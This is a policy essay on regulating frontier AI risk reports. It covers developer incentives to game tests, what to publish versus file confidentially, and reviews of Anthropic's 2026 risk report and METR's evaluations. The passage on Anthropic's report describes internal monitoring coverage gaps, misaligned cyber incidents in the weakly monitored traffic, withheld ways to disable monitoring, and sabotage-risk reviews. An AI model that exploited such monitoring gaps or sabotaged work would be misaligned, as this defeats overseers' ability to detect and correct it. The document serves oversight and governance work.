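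Suppose an honest report would block a release worth $500 million, and the regulator catches one case in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter gaming. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would deter it only where the gain was below $100,000. If the regulator caught half of all cases, a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the European maximum of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, which would deter gaming only at the higher detection rate.

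G rises as the consequences of a bad result become more serious. A government that gains the power to block releases but leaves its checks unchanged therefore makes gaming more attractive. Penalties for false statements help less than the formula suggests, because a company can use any of the four routes without writing anything it knows to be false. A rule that also punished careless testing would cover more gaming, but the regulator would need an agreed minimum standard before it could prove carelessness.

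Gaming can occur even when the stakes are low. Banks appear to have adjusted their models in the 2016 European test even though it had no pass mark, presumably because the results influenced how much capital supervisors asked for. Consequences that increase in steps can reduce the temptation. In the extortion example, the developer's estimate after safeguards was $2.4 million and the limit was $2 million. If exceeding the limit blocks the release, the developer can secure the whole release by finding a reason to cut $0.4 million from its estimate. If it instead has to add some monitoring for each step above $1 million, the same cut would spare it only a little monitoring.

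The regulator could also base its most consequential decisions on results from unseen variants and assigned evaluators, and use the developer's own estimate mainly to decide where to look. The developer would then gain less from a flattering report, but the government would have to pay for enough test runs to defend in court a decision to block a release.

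## Deciding what to publish and what to file in confidence

The regulator has to decide, item by item, which parts of a risk report everyone can read and which parts only officials or a few evaluators can see. Outsiders could check the developer's estimate if the report disclosed everything, but attackers could then read about working attack methods and the known gaps in the developer's safeguards. Publishing only the final figure would tell attackers little, but it would leave nobody able to check the estimate.

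### What model reports leave out

The most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover which threat a test relates to, how the testers tried to draw out the model's ability, how often they ran the test and what result would have changed their conclusion. They apply only to the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test, though readers would at least have enough information to see that it was bad.

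In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist, which all three had helped to write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Even so, seven of the 23 criteria they counted were not even partially met by any report. No report gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the findings that would have led the developer to a different conclusion about the risk.

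The reports also differed in what they left out. Google DeepMind gave error margins for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores without error margins. Readers of Google DeepMind's report could see only that Gemini had improved on earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the report's six results, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

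OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's designers later ran a harder version, in which the model must select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but not that the format might hide an improvement.

Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time, so reports from late 2026 might do better. Their study also covers only one area of risk.

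### A template in three layers

STREAM lets a developer leave a dangerous detail out of its public report without losing marks, provided the developer shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a test question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but leave enough of the question to show how difficult it is.

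The template below extends this approach to a full risk estimate based on government scenarios.

| Item | Public report | Regulator's confidential file | Cleared evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario version | Number and date; any instruction the developer didn't follow | Secret entries; the developer's own scenarios in full | Unpublished variants, kept from the developer |
| Model version | Version tested and how it differs from the one released; whether a more capable internal model exists | Details of internal models and their uses | Access to the tested version |
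| Elicitation effort | Attempts, budget, tools and memory features; scores at several budgets | Prompts and test software | A chance to repeat some tests |
| Safeguards tested | Which were on; how often they failed; share of use monitored | Known ways around them and repair dates | A chance to attack them |
| Raw results | Successes and attempts for each step; one example task, blacked out where necessary | All scores, including those from abandoned tests | Full transcripts, including dangerous ones |
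| Assumptions | Every number and its source | Confidential evidence; alternatives the developer considered | A chance to question the people who chose them |
| Estimate with range | Range and band, with and without safeguards | The full calculation and earlier versions | Enough data to make their own estimate |
| Dissent | Each serious disagreement and the developer's reply | Full comments, with names protected | Private interviews with staff |
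| Changes since the last report | Changes to tests, safeguards and thresholds; corrected figures | Full incident reports | Original logs |

The regulator's file contains the complete written report, but working attack code and the most dangerous transcripts stay on the developer's secure systems. Cleared evaluators inspect them there and report to the regulator. A government office that kept copies of this material from every developer would be an obvious target for spies.

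Dissent belongs in the public report because it can change the result. In the invented extortion example, the estimate after safeguards was $2.4 million. Of this, $0.8 million came from leaks, and the other $1.6 million depended on the developer's assumption that its monitoring would miss half of the criminals. An employee who thought monitoring would miss three-quarters of them would estimate $2.4 million for that part and $3.2 million in total, which would put the model over a limit of $3 million.

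Each developer should put the public entries on a few standard pages at the front of its report, in the same order as other developers, so that readers can compare companies without searching through hundreds of pages.

### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. Comparing it with the template shows which items a developer can already disclose, although the report was not written for government scenarios.

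It did best on changes since the last report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months. In that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, had 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic searched the stored transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

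The report was also unusually specific about some safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, notes that one of the company's monitoring systems checked 25% of the important actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) all occurred in the traffic checked at 0.2%. Readers could not have seen this weakness if the report had said only that Anthropic monitors internal use.

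Anthropic withheld some simple ways to disable the monitoring, partly to keep them out of AI training data. A future model trained on the public report could otherwise learn how to avoid detection, a risk that banks and chemical plants don't have to consider when they publish.

The estimates were much weaker than the template requires. The report rated risks in words such as "low". It had no chapter or rating for offensive cyber operations, although Anthropic's proposed law would require every developer to assess them.

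The company had also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The template would require the company to give its result under both definitions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a largely favourable commentary, thezvi (2026) argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count.

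Anthropic published a critical review of the draft by its own model, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages and code. The review disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. It also criticised the company for blacking out an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A 24-minute review by the developer's own model does not replace an independent one, but publishing it gave readers specific questions to pursue.

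### Who decides what to black out

In its June framework, Anthropic proposes judging the public version of a risk report by whether a reader could follow most of the reasoning and "reach a similar overall conclusion" to someone with all the developer's information.

A regulator could test this by asking ten experts to read the public version and write down an estimate, then read the full version and estimate again. If most of them moved to a higher band, the public version would be leaving out something important.

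The test can't detect what the developer doesn't know. In February, neither Anthropic nor its readers knew that the filters were off, so the report could have passed the test and still understated the risk.

The framework would let developers redact trade secrets, information that would materially compromise public safety or security, and anything the law requires them to withhold. They could redact only as much as necessary and would have to note the nature of each redaction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company more freedom. It lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redaction, but doesn't limit the company to these. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. In the contents list of its February risk report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "[Appendix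 redacted]", which hides the appendix's subject.

The proposed law and the company's policy also differ on outside review. The law would require every covered developer to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review of its evidence, reasoning and redactions. The evaluator could not reveal confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely.

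Under its own policy, Anthropic must obtain such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so serious that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusion. Anthropic's executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) decide whether the redactions are that serious. The trust can also request a review at any time, but The Next Web reports that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

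In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects to a similar redaction rule in OpenAI's proposal. The rule would let developers withhold information to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, categories she calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The developer would both write the report and decide what to remove. OpenAI's proposed annual audit wouldn't solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete.

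Khan wants the law to define what a report must contain and how often it must appear. Each developer would confidentially file a complete version with a regulator, and an adjudicator would settle disputes over redactions. Her objection applies less strongly to Anthropic's proposal, because an outside reviewer would at least see the redacted text. But the reviewer could criticise a redaction, not reverse it.

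The European code comes closer to Khan's remedy. Developers that sign it send their model reports to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They publish only a summary, without sensitive details, and only if the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can check whether the report is complete, but outside scientists may never have the chance to find errors it misses.

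A confidential filing should therefore add to the public report, not replace it. The regulator could also require developers to label each redaction with its legal ground, approximate length and expiry date. The expiry date matters because a flaw fixed in March may no longer need to be secret in September.

### What outside reviewers have found

Most published outside reviews of risk reports come from METR and concern Anthropic. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report and judged its redactions justified on balance. It had read the full text and obtained additional confidential evidence by asking questions, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would secretly undermine people's work, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

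METR (2026) was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. The reviewers objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". They also thought the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

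The reviewers would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if they had seen only Anthropic's evidence. They accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had also given them confidential material, so the main weakness was in the evidence and not the redactions. Without the review, the public could have known that the conclusion was plausible, but not how poorly the report supported it.

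The review came out in May, after Anthropic had released the more capable Mythos Preview. A review this late can't inform the decision to release a model, though it can improve the next report. A regulator could require evaluators to finish the most important sections before release and the rest within a month.

Reviewers can also test a safeguard directly. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which the company had fixed by August. The public needs to know how many the employee found and how many remain, but only the regulator and cleared evaluators need the attack methods.

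METR has since extended this work to other companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence than developers had given in earlier outside evaluations. Participation was still voluntary, and a company that expected a bad review could have refused.

### Chemical plants and terrorists

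In the late 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency planned to put chemical plants' accident plans online, including how far a worst-case gas cloud could spread and how many people lived within reach. The FBI and others warned that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose targets. In August 1999 Congress exempted the worst-case data from freedom-of-information requests and told the government to write new rules for access.

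Under those rules, anyone can read the data on paper for up to ten plants a month in federal reading rooms. Readers can take notes but can't make copies. They can also find out whether an address might be in a plant's danger zone. Emergency planners get wider access for their work, and the law provides for qualified researchers to use the data if they don't pass it on. Most plants also had to explain their worst-case results to the public, usually at a meeting.

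These rules let people learn about the plant near their home while making it hard to produce a national list of the deadliest targets. But they obstruct journalists and campaigners as well as terrorists. One person reading the data for ten plants a month would need about a century to cover the roughly 12,000 plants now included.

A similar problem would arise with AI safeguards. Criminals can already try one company's model to see what it refuses, so publishing its failure rate may not help them much. A table comparing every company's failure rates would show them which model to try first. But the table would also put pressure on the company with the worst safeguards to improve them, and customers would want to see it. The regulator could give the company a few weeks to repair a serious weakness, then publish the comparison whether or not the repair was finished.

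### Bank models and predictable tests

Banks objected to the Federal Reserve's secrecy for a different reason. They argued that they couldn't plan for a capital requirement, or challenge it effectively, when it was based on models they couldn't fully see and scenarios they had no chance to comment on.

American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing*, written when the Fed was still proposing to seek comment on its scenarios, describes the trade-off. Academics and risk managers might spot dangers that supervisors had missed, and the public could see why the Fed had chosen its assumptions. But banks could game more predictable scenarios more easily, and they would have an incentive to lobby against the parts that hurt them most.

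The banks have largely won, and the Fed will now seek comment every year on its models and scenarios. It is too early to know whether banks will use the new information mainly to find errors or to game the test.

For AI, whether to publish a piece of information or file it in confidence should depend on what a developer could do with it. Developers can't change the number of criminal gangs in the world, so the regulator can safely publish its assumption about that number and invite people to correct it. The same is true of the formula and the harm per successful attack. Developers could lobby for lower numbers, but they would have to do it in public.

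A detailed attack scenario is riskier to publish than a general one because a developer can train its model to refuse that attack and little else. But each developer needs the scenario to run its tests, so keeping it from the public would mainly stop independent critics from examining it. The regulator should publish the scenario and keep some variants secret until it has used them.

A comment period also takes time. The regulator could seek comment once a year on its formula and common assumptions, but update a scenario immediately if a new kind of attack appeared. It would publish its reasons the same day and accept comments afterwards.

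### What the regulator should publish

The regulator should publish every scenario it safely can, along with its version number, the reason for including it and the developers' comments. For secret scenarios, it should at least publish how many there are in each risk category. Otherwise, readers might assume that the published list covers every danger the government is worried about.

The regulator should also publish combined results, such as the range of success rates for each scenario and how much that range narrows when every developer uses the same assumptions. But because there are only a handful of frontier developers, combined figures don't protect confidential ones very well. Suppose the regulator reports that criminals got past the monitoring of five developers a total of 30 times in a year. If four of them have disclosed 22 cases between them, anyone can work out that the fifth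 had eight. For information that has to remain secret, the regulator should publish a broad range instead of a total.

Whenever the regulator allows or blocks a release, it should name the scenario, the result and the limit it applied, and explain any change it made to the developer's estimate. If part of the reason is classified, it should say so and show that part to a court or to legislators with security clearance. American developers reportedly already have releases blocked under unspecified criteria, so they don't know what standard to meet and the public can't judge whether the decisions were fair.

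The regulator needs to be equally open about its decisions on redactions. It could publish how many redactions each developer requested, on what grounds, and how many it refused. If it approved all 200 requests in a year, the public would have good reason to ask how carefully it had checked them.
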